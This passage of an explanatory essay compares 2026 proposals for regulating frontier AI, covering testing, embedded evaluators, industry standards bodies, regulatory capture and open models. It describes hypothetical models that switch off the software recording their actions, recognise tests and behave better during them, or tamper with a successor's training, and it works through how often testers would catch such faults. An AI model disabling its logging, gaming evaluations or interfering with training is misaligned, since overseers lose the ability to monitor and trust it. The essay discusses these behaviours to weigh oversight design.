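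Training ends after 90 days. The company's engineers immediately start using the model to write code, which the June proposal would probably allow, since it concerns deployment and Amodei writes mainly about release. Meanwhile, an authorised tester measures the model's hacking and biological skills, first with the safeguards off, to find out what the model can do, and then with them on, to find out what a customer could make it do. The tester also gives the model research tasks to see how much of a scientist's work it can take over.

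For loss of control, the tester runs the model as an agent thousands of times. Suppose that in one run in 1,000, the model switches off the software that records its actions. This is the fault from the accord example, except that it now appears only occasionally. The chance of missing it entirely in 300 runs is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it saw the fault three times in those runs, the accord would leave the company's directors to decide what to do next. Under this proposal, the tester would report to the government, which would refuse the release and give its reasons. The company could sue, because American courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but it would probably have to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

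The company retrains the model and submits it again. The tester finds no fault in another 3,000 runs, and the government approves it. Yet a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs. If customers gave a model with that fault a million tasks a day, it would switch off its records about 100 times a day. The model might also have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. The duty to report incidents and the power to reverse a release are therefore as important as the test.

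### Risks before release, and Amodei's five principles

A test just before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and gives three reasons why such tests come too late. A company may already have used a misaligned model internally for months, and the model could have tampered with the training of its successor. Much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by running the finished model. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but July's events support the argument.

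The June proposal was weakest on its fourth danger, AI that automates research. Such AI speeds up its developer's work as soon as the developer starts using it, so the next model may already be well under way when a pre-release test takes place.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a broader law with five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators could see internal use of models, and the speed limit (the 60- to 90-day wait described earlier) would restrict that use. The government could also block dangerous training. If Congress passed such a law, the company in the example could not put its engineers to work on the next model on day 90, and evaluators would already be watching when the model first switched off its records.

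Amodei called the principles "an early outline". Congress would still have to decide who appoints the evaluators and what happens when they and the company disagree. It would also need to define capabilities research, because an engineer who fixes a bug in the training software may make the next model both safer and more capable.

### Hassabis's standards body and the state legislators' framework

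In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a different kind of regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and those who deal with the public must belong to it. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

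Hassabis's body would likewise get its money from the industry and answer to the federal government. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". But Altman preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the IAEA.

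A body outside the civil service could pay evaluators enough to keep them, and it could start before Congress acted. But until membership became compulsory, a company could avoid its decisions by leaving. FINRA's power comes from a 1938 law. Even with that power, FINRA and its predecessor, on whose board Bernard Madoff had sat, inspected his brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. FINRA blamed this partly on its limited authority, since the fraud took place in a part of his business that it did not regulate.

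The five state legislators who appealed to the companies in September wanted something faster than either regulator. They proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate and outsiders would verify. It would last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, as Bores and colleagues put it. The legislators do not specify in their statement who would judge that, who would appoint the verifiers or what would happen to a company that cheated.

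The companies could fill some of these gaps by contract. For example, each could deposit a large sum that it would lose if the verifiers caught it breaking the agreed limit. In the two-company example, the deposit would serve as the penalty *F* without a regulator, though the companies would still need protection from antitrust law.

### Capture by the industry

David Sacks thinks Amodei's real aim is regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow. Sacks wrote that the aviation-style regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulation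 can coexist with competition. It is less reassuring for AI, which has so few leading companies that losing one or two would matter much more.

Regulators can also rely too heavily on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing staff misled the agency about new flight-control software. The agency approved the design without understanding it properly. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, in March 2019, when China and other countries had already done so. The grounding was effective once ordered, and kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months.

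Another risk of Amodei's option of private testers is that developers could pick the most lenient one. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status to move from the Comptroller's office to another federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier on banks and was also funded by their fees. Countrywide had to sell itself to a rival the next year, and Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010. A law on AI testing could avoid this problem by letting the government assign a tester to each model and paying testers from a common fund.

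### Too few experts, and delay

Placing teams of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, and METR has about 35 employees. Governments could hire or train more inspectors, but many of the people who know how frontier models work are employed by the companies that make them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A rushed expansion could therefore produce many inspectors who have full access but don't know enough to recognize what is important.

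Too few inspectors would also mean long queues. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. A law could set a deadline for testing, but legislators would have to decide what happens when the tester misses it. If the company could then release the model, it would have an incentive to answer the tester's questions slowly. If the company had to keep waiting, a president could delay releases by leaving the tester's posts empty, which is also a weakness of the Sanders–Casar pause. Charging companies fees may help pay for more inspectors. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies for reviews and hire more staff. Approval times fell by roughly half over the rest of the decade, but the agency came to depend partly on the industry's money.

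Sacks also argues that waiting for approval would handicap the United States against China. If each review took 60 days and an American company were six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, its customers would get each model two months later, and its lead in the market would shrink to four months. The lead would not keep shrinking with each new model, because the company could train the next one during the review. A release test would therefore do some harm to the American lead, but only a limited amount. A ban on internal use during the review would do more harm, and it would also do more to slow the race.

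### Small developers and open models

Startups would find certification harder than OpenAI or Google would. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting developers below a certain size. Whether such rules protect smaller companies depends on the threshold. At $2 an hour per chip, the training run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier costs about $140 million. A hypothetical $5 million review would add less than 4% to that cost, but more than a third to the $14 million cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. A threshold high enough to spare startups, however, would also exempt a growing number of dangerous models over time.

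Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, but a release test is bound to be stricter for them. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so the tester has to judge the model without safeguards, and the government cannot reverse the release later. An open model could fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities would pass. Sacks objects on principle, because he considers AI "too powerful to centralize". Others may think stricter treatment is fair if open models are more dangerous. An American regulator could do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download, though it could forbid American companies to run it for customers.

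### Sponsors, money and bills by December 2026

The embedded evaluators were the furthest along, because Anthropic did not have to wait for a law.

| Proposal | Who put it forward | Money | Form by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei | At least $1 billion each expected from Anthropic and Accenture over five years | At work in Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Aviation-style regulator | Anthropic | "Substantial financial backing" intended by Anthropic | A legislative proposal written by the company |
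| Five principles | Amodei | No public budget set out | An outline for a federal law |
| Industry standards body | Hassabis | Would come from the industry | A published proposal |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | Five state legislators | None in their statement | A public appeal to the companies |

None of the three regulatory plans in the table had become law. The bills from Senator Warner and from Sanders and Casar would create different institutions.

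On 9 October the Trump administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. This requirement does not let inspectors into a company or stop a release. In his November essay, Amodei backed three existing bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They aim to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and would not create an AI inspector in the United States.
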